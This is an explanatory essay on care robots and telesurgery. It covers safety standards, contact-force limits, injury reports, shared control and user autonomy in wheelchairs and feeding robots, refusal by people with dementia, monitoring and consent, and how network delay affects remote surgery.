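Prather and Keller suggest grading robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0, the robot simply loses power. At level 1, brakes absorb its movement. At level 2, it curls up to take less space, regardless of what is around it. At level 3, it observes its surroundings and moves to a safe position. A sub-level adds enough reserve power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails. At level 4, the robot always positions itself so that a collapse would endanger nobody, for instance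 by keeping a pose from which it would fall away from people.

The scale works well for bystanders but badly for someone in the robot's arms. A level 2 robot that curled up around a resident would crush her. A level 4 robot could not fall away from a person it was carrying. The best remaining option would be for the robot to use its reserve power to kneel and put her down, if the fault had not affected the joints it needs to kneel.

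*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling in advance means the robot has less far to fall if it does fall. This is a sensible precaution for a robot that people only occasionally pass, but a care robot works close to people and would have to kneel all day.

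A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids most of this. But it can't climb stairs, and makers of humanoids argue that human-shaped robots can use buildings and tools made for people. That is a good reason to give legs to a robot that carries laundry upstairs, but a much weaker reason to let it carry a resident, at least until someone has shown that it can lose power at any point in the lift without dropping her.

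### What ISO 13482 requires, and what it leaves out

The main safety standard for care robots outside medicine is ISO 13482, from 2014. Under it, manufacturers should identify a robot's hazards and reduce them, preferably by design. Under the 2024 draft revision, manufacturers should deal with many hazards in the same order, first designing out the danger, then adding safeguards, and finally informing the user about any remaining risk. The draft also has clauses on power failure, braking, force control, instability while carrying loads, and moving a robot in an emergency. The last of these matters because someone must be able to move a stopped robot that is pinning a person.

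The draft also has a method for deciding how reliable a safety function must be, based on how severe the injury would be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. Under this method, a lifting robot should need very reliable brakes, since a resident in a sling can't do anything to avoid an injury.

However, the draft does not apply to robots as medical devices and does "not provide any requirements for transportation of persons with service robots". ISO's committee also removed the 2014 edition's clauses on person carriers, which are robots that transport people. Another draft, planned as a common base for service and industrial robots, also excludes "transportation or lifting of (a) person(s)" from its scope.

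On 24 July 2025, ISO registered the final draft of its revised standard 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval. ISO's catalogue still listed the revision as under development in June 2026, so the 2014 edition was still in force then.

ISO is developing a safety standard for robots that must balance actively. According to the proposal, which the British standards body BSI posted, ISO previously had no safety standard for industrial robots of this kind, either published or in development. ISO approved the project in May 2025. In February 2026, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish the standard in about May 2028. By June 2026 they had a committee draft, an early version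 on which members still comment.

That draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. It excludes robots that people wear or ride, and lists household, medical and rehabilitation robots as examples of robots outside its scope. For robots outside industry, it refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. But Prather and Keller found that the existing specialised standards assume a robot with a fixed or stable base, and the revision of ISO 13482 has no requirements for carrying people. Neither standard would therefore cover a humanoid lifting a resident out of bed, although many people want humanoids to do that job.

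Existing standards cover part of this gap. ISO 10535 covers ordinary patient hoists, and IEC 80601-2-78 covers rehabilitation exoskeletons that count as medical devices. A manufacturer could also seek medical-device approval for a lifting humanoid. But a hoist stays upright on its wide base when the power is off, and a test for hoists would not show whether a humanoid could put a resident down after losing a knee motor. ISO has a separate draft on measuring how well legged service robots move, but its tests are expressly not for validating safety. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires them, so a care home that wants proof of safe lowering will have to ask for it.

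### How fast a robot may touch someone

Stopping also matters in ordinary collisions, where a robot must be moving slowly enough to touch a person safely. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, set limits on contact with different parts of the body. ISO has since added the specification's method to ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of its industrial robot standard that covers installations.

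The method treats the body part as a spring. If a robot meets a person's chest at speed *v*, the energy that the chest has to absorb is ½μ*v*². Here μ is the *reduced mass* of the robot and the body part, found by multiplying their two masses and dividing by their sum. The chest compresses until it has stored all this energy, which happens when the force *F* satisfies *F*²/2*k* = ½μ*v*², where *k* is the stiffness of the chest. Rearranging gives the highest permissible speed:

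*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. It allows 140 newtons of sustained force and 280 newtons in a brief impact. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kilograms, μ is 40 × 20/60, or 13.3 kilograms. The speed limit is then 280/√(13.3 × 25,000), or about 0.49 metres per second, the speed of a slow walk.

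| Collision with the chest | Force limit | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult, 20 kg robot | 280 N | 13.3 kg | 0.49 m/s |
| Healthy adult, 5 kg robot | 280 N | 4.4 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| Healthy adult with back to a wall, 20 kg robot | 280 N | 20 kg | 0.40 m/s |
| Healthy adult, 66 kg humanoid moving as one mass | 280 N | 24.9 kg | 0.35 m/s |
| Frail adult, 20 kg robot, force limit halved | 140 N | 13.3 kg | 0.24 m/s |
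| Frail adult with back to a wall, force limit halved | 140 N | 20 kg | 0.20 m/s |

The table gives some support to Edsinger's argument for light robots, since a 5-kilogram arm can safely move much faster than a 20-kilogram one. It also shows that a wall behind the person matters, because someone who can't move backwards absorbs more of the energy and may remain pinned afterwards. The higher limit applies only to the first half-second, after which the force must drop to 140 newtons. A robot that brakes and freezes while still pressing on someone could break that rule, so it has to back off.

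A 66-kilogram humanoid that topples like a pole releases about 530 joules, more than 300 times the collision energy at the chest limit, which is about 1.6 joules. Only part of the 530 joules would go into a person underneath, but no plausible padding would make up the difference.

The limits may not suit the people who need care. The specification's pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. These limits probably give a healthy worker a safety margin, because pain normally starts well before injury. For a resident with osteoporosis, that margin may be small or absent. Her skin may also tear when something rubs it sideways, which a limit on direct pressure does not address. A pain threshold also means little for someone with a spinal injury who feels nothing in the affected part, or for someone with advanced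 dementia who can't report the pain.

In a footnote, the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 asks whether the figures in some of the standards it borrows, including one on how fast people approach machines, are suitable for the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". The same question applies to contact forces. The halved limit in the table is only an illustration, but it shows how caution slows a robot. Halving the force halves the speed, so the robot takes twice as long to cross the last metre to the bed.

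The formula doesn't apply to lifting. To hold a 60-kilogram woman, a robot must push up on her with about 590 newtons, more than twice the impact limit for the chest. That force is harmless if wide supports spread it under her back and thighs, but dangerous if a narrow metal forearm concentrates it. Prather and Keller therefore describe helping an elderly person out of bed as beyond the current standard for collaborative robots.

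### Who has been hurt

Most of the humanoid robot injuries that have drawn attention happened at shows. In Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, a Unitree G1 humanoid loses its balance in front of a crowd in China, and a man who appears to be its operator tries to steady it. The robot falls, thrashes and kicks him in the nose. Eren Chen, who says he works for the robot maker Booster Robotics, blamed training that rewards the robot for getting up by any means. Chen may be a competitor, and the video isn't enough to confirm his explanation, but Futurism notes that other G1s have often thrashed after falling. If a robot falls near patients, the safe response would usually be to lie still.

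*Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that another humanoid accidentally kicked a child during a martial arts display in China, although the incident ended well. Futurism also reports that a whistleblower at the American company Figure AI alleged that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and left a deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. These cases show that humanoids can hit people hard enough to hurt them. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the hours that the robots spent near people without incident.

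The US Food and Drug Administration warns that falls from patient lifts have caused head injuries, fractures and deaths. In a 2019 case report, van Herpen and colleagues described two fractures during use of a powered exoskeleton. Fractures are a particular danger for people whose leg bones have weakened after years of paralysis. These sources cover older machines, and neither gives an injury rate for robots that lift or carry people autonomously. Few such robots have left the laboratory.

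Official statistics might not show when robots harm the people they care for. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, but had to search for them by keyword in a database of deaths at work. That database would not include a resident killed when a robot dropped her, because she was not working. Research on humanoids concentrates on physical safety, according to *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, but it pays less attention to standards and has been slow to adopt them.

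Injuries from lifting people by hand are much better documented. In 2010, US nursing aides, orderlies and attendants suffered 27,020 musculoskeletal injuries that kept them off work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That was 249 for every 10,000 workers, more than seven times the average for all occupations. Thomas Waters, a NIOSH researcher, recommended in 2007 that care workers manually lift no more than 35 pounds (16 kilograms) of a patient's weight, even in good conditions. A 60-kilogram resident weighs nearly four times that limit. Manual lifting can also hurt residents, for instance when a worker pulls on a weak shoulder.

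These figures strongly support using machines to lift people, but not humanoids in particular. An ordinary hoist takes the weight off the worker's back, stays upright without power and moves only when someone operates it. But somebody has to fetch it and fit the sling, and a hurried worker may lift by hand instead. A robot that brought the hoist to the bed would make lifting by hand less tempting, without having to hold the resident.

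## Control by the person who receives the care

A care home could have adequate human control of its robots while a resident had no say in anything, because that control can lie with a nurse, a daughter or an engineer. For example, having a robot bring a hoist to the bed doesn't determine who decides that the resident should get up. She has the most at stake, and she is often the best informed, since only she knows that a strap is pinching her or that she hasn't finished swallowing.

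### Deciding and doing

Disabled people argued about who should control their care long before anyone offered them robots. In 1972, activists in Berkeley, California, including Ed Roberts, whom polio had paralysed from the neck down, founded a Center for Independent Living. The independent living movement distinguishes doing something oneself from deciding whether and how it is done. In its view, a man who can't dress himself lives independently if he hires an assistant and tells her when to come and which shirt he wants, while a man who can button his own shirt does not if the ward decides when he may get dressed.

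An traces a similar idea to Bart Collopy's 1988 article on long-term care. People can exercise self-determination by deciding what should be done and having an assistant do it. A robot can take the assistant's place, and it may then give the person more self-determination even though it makes most of the movements.

A robot that works out its own movements can make eating much faster while the person still chooses the food. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a man who had access to a robot arm without any autonomous features. He estimated that steering it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. The study's own robot, which worked out the movements itself, averaged a minute and a half. At those speeds, a lunch of twenty bites would take an impractical fifteen hours with the first arm and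 half an hour with the second.

If a woman's tremor makes her hit door frames, her nursing home may take away her powered wheelchair and have staff push her. A smart wheelchair, which uses sensors to steer around obstacles, can give her back the choice of where to go by taking over some of the steering.

Doing a task oneself still has value, though. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, warn that residents who let a robot help with simple tasks, such as turning on a light, could lose mental stimulation and, gradually, self-determination. Someone who has worked out her own way of eating may also gain nothing from a feeding arm. The independent living movement would ask her which tasks she wants to keep doing herself.

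### How shared control works

Shared control starts with the user's signal, which may come from a joystick, a button beside the head or a tube that responds to sips and puffs of air. These devices can send only a little information at a time. A joystick can control only two joints at once, while a typical robot arm has six, so a user who moved every joint herself would have to keep switching between them.

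The robot fills in the rest of the user's command by estimating where she wants to go. Suppose a woman in a smart wheelchair could be heading for a window straight ahead or a bathroom door to her left, and the software starts by treating the two as equally likely. She nudges the joystick to the left. If people who want the door make that movement four times as often as people who want the window, the odds in favour of the door become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A second nudge of the same kind, if the software treats it as separate evidence, raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

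The chair can also use her habits to guess where she wants to go. If she has gone to the window on nine of the last ten evenings, it starts by giving the door a 10 per cent chance. One nudge towards the door raises that only to 31 per cent, and a second raises it to 64 per cent. A chair that learns her routines is convenient on ordinary days but slower to obey when she wants something different.

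Next, the software blends her command with its own. In a simple version,

*v* = (1 − *a*)*u* + *ar*

where *u* is the velocity she asks for, *r* is the velocity that the robot calculates for its guessed goal, *v* is how the chair moves, and *a* is the robot's share, between 0 and 1. Many designs increase *a* as the robot becomes more confident.

Now suppose the software guesses wrong and steers for the door, 30 degrees to the left, when she wants to go straight ahead to the window. Both commands have a speed of 0.6 metres per second. With equal shares, the chair veers 15 degrees left when she pushes straight ahead, and she can straighten it by pushing 30 degrees to the right. If the robot's share is 0.8, its command moves the chair left at 0.24 metres per second, and she can counter with at most 0.12 to the right. The chair still responds to her joystick, but no joystick position can stop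 it veering left, so she can't steer to the window.

When a wheelchair user corrects the robot, a good design treats her correction as evidence that the software misjudged what she wanted, and reduces the robot's share of control. It also stops the chair when she lets go of the joystick, even if the software has high confidence in its guess. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, a 2024 study of shared control by people with limited arm movement, states that users accept a robot more readily if it communicates the movement it intends. The paper treats this as a matter of acceptance, but the signal also gives the user time to object. For example, a robotic arm could shine a light on a cup before reaching for it.

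A robotic wheelchair can always be allowed to override its user to prevent a collision or a fall down a staircase, because it can detect these dangers without predicting where the user wants to go.

People can feel less in control even when a robot correctly guesses what they want. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Collier, Narayan and Admoni in which more robot autonomy made people better at a grasping task but reduced their sense of control.

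### How much control people want

In their own study, Yang and colleagues examined how control over a household robot affects this feeling. They showed 21 people a 90-second video of a Stretch robot and described four ways of running it. For each one, participants used a five-point scale to answer six questions on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility. The ratings below are predictions from a statistical model the researchers fitted to the answers.

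| How the robot works | Who shapes its behaviour | Predicted feeling of control |
|---|---|---|
| The user drives it remotely | User | 3.4 |
| It works alone after the user has taught it | User | 2.5 |
| It works alone as supplied | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A professional drives it remotely | Operator | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator |

When the user was in charge, letting the robot act alone lowered the score by about 0.9 points. When an outsider was in charge, whether they had programmed the robot or were driving it made no significant difference. People minded a stranger's control more than a machine's autonomy, which fits the movement's distinction well. The figure for a trusted operator also fits, since a disabled person who hires an assistant likewise relies on another person's hands.

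The same participants then ranked the four robots for household tasks. For watering plants and fetching the post, they mostly chose a robot that worked alone, whether they or the manufacturer had programmed it. For playing a board game with a sick mother or feeding the dog, more of them wanted to drive the robot themselves. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching prescribed medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot, and the fully autonomous robot came last for both tasks.

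Yang and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, asked them to imagine the robots, and left disabled users to future research. Saying in a questionnaire that you want full control takes no effort, but someone recovering from an operation might feel differently after steering a robot towards a medicine bottle for ten minutes. Some participants did rank the user-driven robot lower because they doubted their ability to control it.

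Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested several versions of a feeding robot with ten potential users, people aged 28 to 57 with mobility impairments. In a laboratory, a robot arm fed them pieces of fruit with a fork. In the version with the least autonomy, the participants chose how the fork should pierce the fruit and how and when it should approach the mouth. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these choices. The researchers also deliberately made the robot fail in some trials, and showed videos of the versions to eight more people online.

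The study found no statistically significant differences in preference between the versions, but users may still have had a preference, because a study of ten people could detect only a large one. The experiment also didn't include a fully autonomous version, so participants had to compare the others with a fully autonomous one they had used earlier. Even in the least autonomous version, the robot planned and carried out every movement. The experiment therefore mostly compared ways of sharing a few small decisions, which is narrower than the question in the study's title, whether more autonomy is always better.

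In the comments, one man with quadriplegia wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed, which he wanted to set himself. Another participant liked eating quietly with nobody around. On average, participants would accept the robot failing to pick up about 30 per cent of bites and making errors in delivering 25 per cent. At twenty bites a meal, that is about six failed pick-ups and five delivery errors. Because the arm stopped when it touched anything and had an operator beside it, these figures reflect how much annoyance participants would accept rather than how much danger.

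### Eating with a robot at home

Few disabled people have tried these robots in their own homes. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports that Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and now uses a Stretch, fed himself at home with an earlier kind of robot. *FEAST* (2025) describes a system that users can adapt to their own habits. Two people who need help with eating, and who also worked on the research, each had three meals with it at home and adapted it each time.

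*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a robot arm that a man with quadriplegia helped design. For a long time, he had let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". He died months before the planned trial in his home. A friend, also with quadriplegia, took his place and used the arm at home for five days, feeding himself ten meals.

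The arm stops if it measures more than one newton of force, about the weight of a small apple, as it approaches the face. The user can pause it at any time, choose what it should do next or steer it himself. Control passes back and forth between the user and the robot, whereas blending combines their commands.

He needed all of these options. Reflections from his forehead caused errors in the software that detected his face, so he had a caregiver put a cap on him. In some light he didn't trust the arm near his eyes, so he changed its resting position to let him bring the fork to his mouth by pressing one button, which turned a single joint. Nobody on the research team had planned this. In six of the ten meals, the arm delivered about 80 per cent or more of the bites by itself, and in the other four it worked partly by itself and partly under his control. He called the experience "weirdly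 empowering", although he said it took three times as long.

He still needed other people's help to eat with the robot. An occupational therapist raised his rating at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", which means a caregiver stands by to help. Researchers set up the arm and cut the food before each meal. He expected his caregivers to offer to feed him instead if this preparation took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable. His control over meals therefore depended partly on whether someone had ten minutes to set up the robot.

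In a separate trial, the man who had used the robot at home and five other people ate with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. They generally rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence, but some managed it much better than others. One man sorted out eight problems during his meal, and researchers stepped in once. One woman sorted out two, and researchers stepped in ten times, so being able to override the robot helped her much less. The home user is also an author of the paper, so his five days with the robot show what a skilled and committed user can do with help nearby, not what most people could do.

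### When someone with dementia refuses

All these users could say what they wanted and understand the consequences. Dementia can take away both abilities, though seldom completely or all at once. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate their choice. The test applies to each decision separately, so a woman may be able to refuse a bath but not to judge the risk of missing her heart medication. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.

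Robots are poorly equipped to apply this test. Akinrintoyo and Salomons tried a prototype with people who have dementia, and it often failed even to recognise their speech. The practical question is therefore what the robot should do until someone knows whether the refusal is considered. It could obey, delay, try to persuade the person or call a human.

Zhong and Schmiedel studied a mild version of this problem at a Swiss nursing home through interviews and group discussions with 23 people: five residents, eight care workers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The proposed robot would remind residents about therapy sessions and walk with them to the room. Every group agreed that a resident may refuse in the end, but all groups except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her first.

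The groups disagreed, however, about the journey back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. A care worker objected that some residents can't judge the danger and that in such cases "safety comes first". Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff, who can step in if necessary. These steps are sensible, but they were easier to agree on because missing one therapy session rarely does lasting harm. Participants also had to be capable of an interview or a long discussion, which probably excluded people with advanced dementia.

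Harder cases differ mainly in how soon the harm comes. The table is a proposal based on the time test.

| What she does | When serious harm could follow | What the robot should do at once | What the human must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a tablet | Often after hours | Accept, report it and ask again later | Whether she understands, and how much the dose matters |
| Heads outside at night | Within minutes | Call someone and keep talking to her | Whether to walk with her or bring her back |
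| Says "stop" during a lift | Within seconds if it lets go | Hold still, then lower her onto the nearest bed or chair | Whether and how to move her later |

The case for obeying her is strongest when she refuses the tablet, because it's her body and she may have a good reason, such as that the drug makes her dizzy. If the robot reports that reason, the nurse learns something useful. But the patient may also be refusing because she wrongly believes she has already taken the tablet. If the robot obeys her then, she misses a dose she wants to take.

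When a person refuses care, the robot can often wait and ask again, because someone who is frightened or tired at eight o'clock may be content to accept it at nine. Waiting is honest only if the robot tells her that it will ask again. If it responds to every refusal by postponing the care, it never accepts a refusal.

*Persuasion* can support a decision by giving a resident information she has forgotten. A therapist in the Swiss study said that staff try at least twice to motivate a resident, but doubted that a robot could tell when she was still undecided and when she would not be persuaded. A robot's patience, which supporters count as an advantage, becomes a risk here, because a nurse eventually stops asking while a robot can continue until the resident gives in from exhaustion. Somebody should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance. Tone also matters. *The Promises and Challenges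 for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, describes a pilot study in which eleven older adults and nine family carers met a talking humanoid, and many worried about patronising or childish language.

*Calling a human* brings in someone who can judge whether the patient understands, but it takes staff time. If the nurse always overrules her refusal, she has no more control than if the robot had overruled it. The call protects her self-determination only if the nurse is free to let her go without the tablet.

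At night, the robot's call to the nurse may come too late. A resident walking at 0.8 metres per second reaches a road 100 metres away in about two minutes. If the nurse needs four minutes to arrive, the robot must also gain time by talking to the resident or walking with her. Blocking the door would gain more time, but it would restrain an adult against her will and be dangerous in a fire. An enclosed garden with lights would let her go out freely and safely.

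If a woman says "stop" while a robot is moving her from her bed to a wheelchair, the robot should put her down in the nearest safe place. If that is the wheelchair, the robot should tell her why it put her there and not move her again until someone has come. If the bed is nearer, it should return her to the bed, even if she needs to get up because the sheets are wet. The argument for ignoring "stop" is that being half lifted is dangerous and finishing takes only seconds. Lying in wet sheets for another ten minutes is also unpleasant, but carrying on would teach her that saying "stop" has no effect on a machine that is holding her. She might also struggle, which would make her harder to hold.

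Respess and colleagues would go further in letting the robot make ethical judgments. They want software that weighs a person's character, the act and its consequences, and then works out what is obligatory or forbidden. One of their examples is knowing when to dispense medicine that the patient hasn't asked for. The patient can leave the tablet in the tray, but someone with poor memory may swallow whatever a machine offers, including a second dose. The doctor can decide in advance, with the patient and her family, which drugs the robot may offer and how often, so that the robot doesn't have to make that ethical judgment itself.

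### Being watched

A robot needs to watch a person to some extent to detect and report a fall, but people who provide care disagree about how much it should watch. Zhong and Schmiedel describe research by Kim and colleagues, who asked caregivers and medical staff about a robot that uses a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. The medical staff were concerned for the older person's dignity and thought the robot should stop filming when the person asked. The caregivers considered watching part of their duty, even if it meant some loss of dignity.

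Kim and colleagues' findings led to software that analyses the position of a person's joints instead of storing camera footage, so nobody can look at pictures of them undressed. The software still has to process the image, and a record of joint movements could show how often the person goes to the toilet and how long they take. A device that sends one alert after a fall and keeps nothing else would reveal much less. A fair assessment would also compare these devices with existing care, in which a night worker may open the person's door every few hours to check on them, and some people would prefer a sensor.

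One Swiss resident expected the robot to keep whatever he or she told it confidential. The care workers broadly agreed but made an exception for residents' physical and mental condition, which many people would want to keep private. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should ask for consent before it shares such information. Asking works for low mood but not for chest pain in someone too confused to answer, so residents should know beforehand which emergencies the robot will always report. An mentions an older person who wanted devices to tell others that he or she was happy. People can reasonably want to control how others see them, but a nurse who relies on the device's report could miss depression.

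Respess and colleagues recommend keeping the robot's language software offline and encrypted in the home. This protects the resident from outside companies and from remote operators who could otherwise see into the house. It does not protect the resident from a son or manager who has the password, and the resident may want privacy from them most.

### Consent that fades

A man in the early stages of dementia might agree to a robot with a camera, then two years later not remember agreeing and be frightened when it enters his room. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that others should respect the choices people made while competent, even after dementia has taken hold, because those choices express their view of their whole life. If the man chose the robot so that he could stay at home with his wife, removing it because he is now afraid could defeat what he cared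 about most. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the person living now has interests of his own, which an earlier self could not fully foresee. In this case, those interests include not being frightened by the robot.

For care robots, Dresser's view is usually more persuasive. Few people who sign a form accepting a new machine know what it will be like to live with it while confused, and a family can often change the robot's voice, its hours or the rooms it enters without giving it up. Dworkin's view is stronger when the only alternative to the robot is a move that the man always dreaded.

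Families can also ask for consent repeatedly instead of relying on a single agreement. The robot in the Marquises' flat in New Hampshire asks Brian for a yes or a no before each exercise session, so he can refuse that day's session even if he has forgotten last year's agreement. Repeated consent is a weaker safeguard for monitoring, because a camera does not request permission each day, and a person who has forgotten it is there will not object. Someone who knows that person has to notice whether they cover the lens, avoid the room or stop undressing for bed, and needs the authority to switch the camera off.

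## Surgery at a distance

A patient under general anaesthetic can't object to anything, so the surgical team has complete control during an operation. In telesurgery, the surgeon operates the robot from outside the patient's operating room. She still decides every movement, unlike a surgeon using a robot that carries out steps by itself. But she can lose control if the video reaches her too late or the connection breaks, whether because of an accident or an attack.

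### From hand to eye

The surgeon sits at a console, holds two handles and watches a magnified picture of the patient's insides. Each movement goes through the same loop:

1. Sensors in the handles measure the position and angle of her hands.
2. The console encodes these measurements as commands and sends them over the network.
3. The robot's computer works out how its joints must move, often scaling the movement down, and its motors move the instruments.
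4. A camera inside the patient films the result, and an encoder compresses the video.
5. The network carries the video back, and a decoder unpacks it for her display.
6. She sees what her instruments did and adjusts her hands.

Video contains much more data than commands do, and compressing and unpacking it takes time. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) used a prototype whose console sent 1,000 commands a second. Compressing and unpacking the video took about 50 milliseconds (ms), and they allowed 20 ms for a typical Japanese network. They therefore considered 70 ms the shortest realistic delay, not counting the additional delay from the motors.

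Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, measured these parts of the delay during operations on 18 patients. The total was about 80 ms, of which the network round trip took 38 ms, coding 20 ms and the display 21 ms. Many papers report only the network delay, so if a hospital advertises a 38 ms delay, its surgeon may wait more than twice as long to see the result of her movements.

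### What distance costs

Light travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second in glass fibre, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. In June 2025, a surgeon in Florida operated on a patient in Angola through 10,000 miles, or about 16,000 kilometres, of cable, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Leads Groundbreaking Prostatectomy on Patient 7,000 Miles Away* (2025). The signal's journey in one direction took at least

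16,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.08 s = 80 ms

The surgeon had to wait for his command to arrive and for the picture to come back, which took 160 ms over the cable alone. Video coding and display probably brought the delay to about 200 ms, not counting the motors. Better equipment can shorten the delay from coding and display, but not the delay from the cable. Even a straight cable between the two places, about 7,000 miles apart, would need 113 ms for the round trip.

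In October 2026, the same surgeon operated between two Florida hospitals 35 miles (56 kilometres) apart. Light travels that distance and back in 0.56 ms, so almost all of the delay must have come from the equipment and the network's switching.

The table compares the minimum time light would take to travel through fibre with reported delays. The delays come from Tai and colleagues; Wang, Xia and colleagues' *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (2026); the Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away*; and two reviews, *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* and *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery*.

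| Connection | One-way distance | Light needs, there and back | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prostate removal over 5G, a mobile network | 52 km | 0.5 ms | 140 ms on average, 464 ms at worst |
| Hefei to Hangzhou | 450 km | 4.5 ms | 17 ms, network only |
| London to Gibraltar | 2,400 km | 24 ms | 60 ms, from hand to robot |
| Beijing to Urumqi | 2,800 km | 28 ms | 48 ms, network only |
| New York to Strasbourg | About 7,000 km of cable | 70 ms | 155 ms |

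Over short distances, the type of connection can affect delay far more than the distance does. The 5G operation had the longest delays in the table apart from the transatlantic one, and its peak delay was longer than that operation's too. The surgeon still finished without complications.

### When delay begins to matter

*Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review by Rayman and colleagues on how surgeons work with delayed video. When the delay is short, they reach a target as quickly as usual, but when it is longer, they swing back and forth around it. For example, a surgeon reaching for a needle may still see her instrument short of it after the instrument has arrived, so she keeps moving and overshoots. She then pulls back too far for the same reason.

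Delay is a bigger problem when the target moves, as organs do when a patient breathes. To test this, Nankaku and colleagues put their tasks on a platform that slid back and forth 12 times a minute with an amplitude of 1 centimetre. The platform's top speed was about 12.6 millimetres per second, so with a 160 ms delay the target could move about 2 millimetres before the instrument reached the place where the surgeon saw it.

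The 34 participants ranged from medical students to surgeons with years of robotic experience. In the hardest task, they passed rings from one instrument to the other and placed them on rods.

| Delay | Time for the ring task | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 s | – |
| 70 ms | 47.0 s | 15% |
| 100 ms | 51.2 s | 26% |
| 150 ms | 58.7 s | 44% |

Mistakes such as dropped rings rose steeply only when the delay increased from 200 to 300 ms. Nankaku and colleagues suggest that people may have limited their mistakes by working more slowly, and conclude that delays of up to 100 ms may be acceptable. Everyone faced the delays in the same order, from shortest to longest, so tiredness may have exaggerated the effect of delay, or practice may have hidden some of it.

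Earlier researchers were more lenient. In experiments with stationary targets, teams accepted delays of 250, 300 and even 500 ms. The team behind the 2001 transatlantic operation proposed a limit of 330 ms after operating remotely on six pigs and one woman. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes a test between Baltimore and Singapore in which researchers considered anything below 700 ms acceptable. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks, which range from putting a pin in a hole to stitching a moving organ.

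The surgeon in the Angolan operation, Vipul Patel, said there was no perceptible delay. He may well not have noticed one, since Tai and colleagues cite research suggesting that surgeons do not perceive delays under 200 ms. But Nankaku and colleagues' participants slowed down at 70 ms, so a delay can affect surgeons' work even if they don't notice it. The delay from Patel's cable alone exceeded Nankaku and colleagues' 100 ms limit, and the video equipment probably brought the total close to the range where mistakes multiplied. His experience of nearly 20,000 robotic prostate removals must have helped. He also leads the research, so his impression is weaker evidence than a log of the delay and a video that independent surgeons have checked for errors.

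Slowness is also more dangerous at some moments than others. A surgeon can spend an extra half-hour on a routine dissection without much harm to the patient, but she has to stop a bleeding artery quickly.

### The operations so far

In September 2001, the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux, working from New York, used a robot called ZEUS to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The operation took 54 minutes and had no complications. It showed that transatlantic surgery was possible, but it involved only one patient and used a private line. The American College of Surgeons says the telecommunications of the time made it too difficult to repeat. In 2003, Mehran Anvari and colleagues reported 21 operations between two Canadian hospitals, with delays of 135 to 140 ms and no major complications during surgery.

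The best evidence now comes from China, where Tai and colleagues studied 18 patients who had remote surgery for kidney or prostate cancer over distances of 450 to 2,200 kilometres. Every operation succeeded, but the study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether patients would have done better with a surgeon in the room.

Wang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of telesurgery. They assigned 72 patients to a distant surgeon or a local one, both using the same kind of robot. Nine patients withdrew, mainly because they lacked confidence in Chinese-made robots and telesurgery. All 32 remote operations succeeded, compared with 30 of 31 local ones. Blood loss, operating time and recovery did not clearly differ between the groups.

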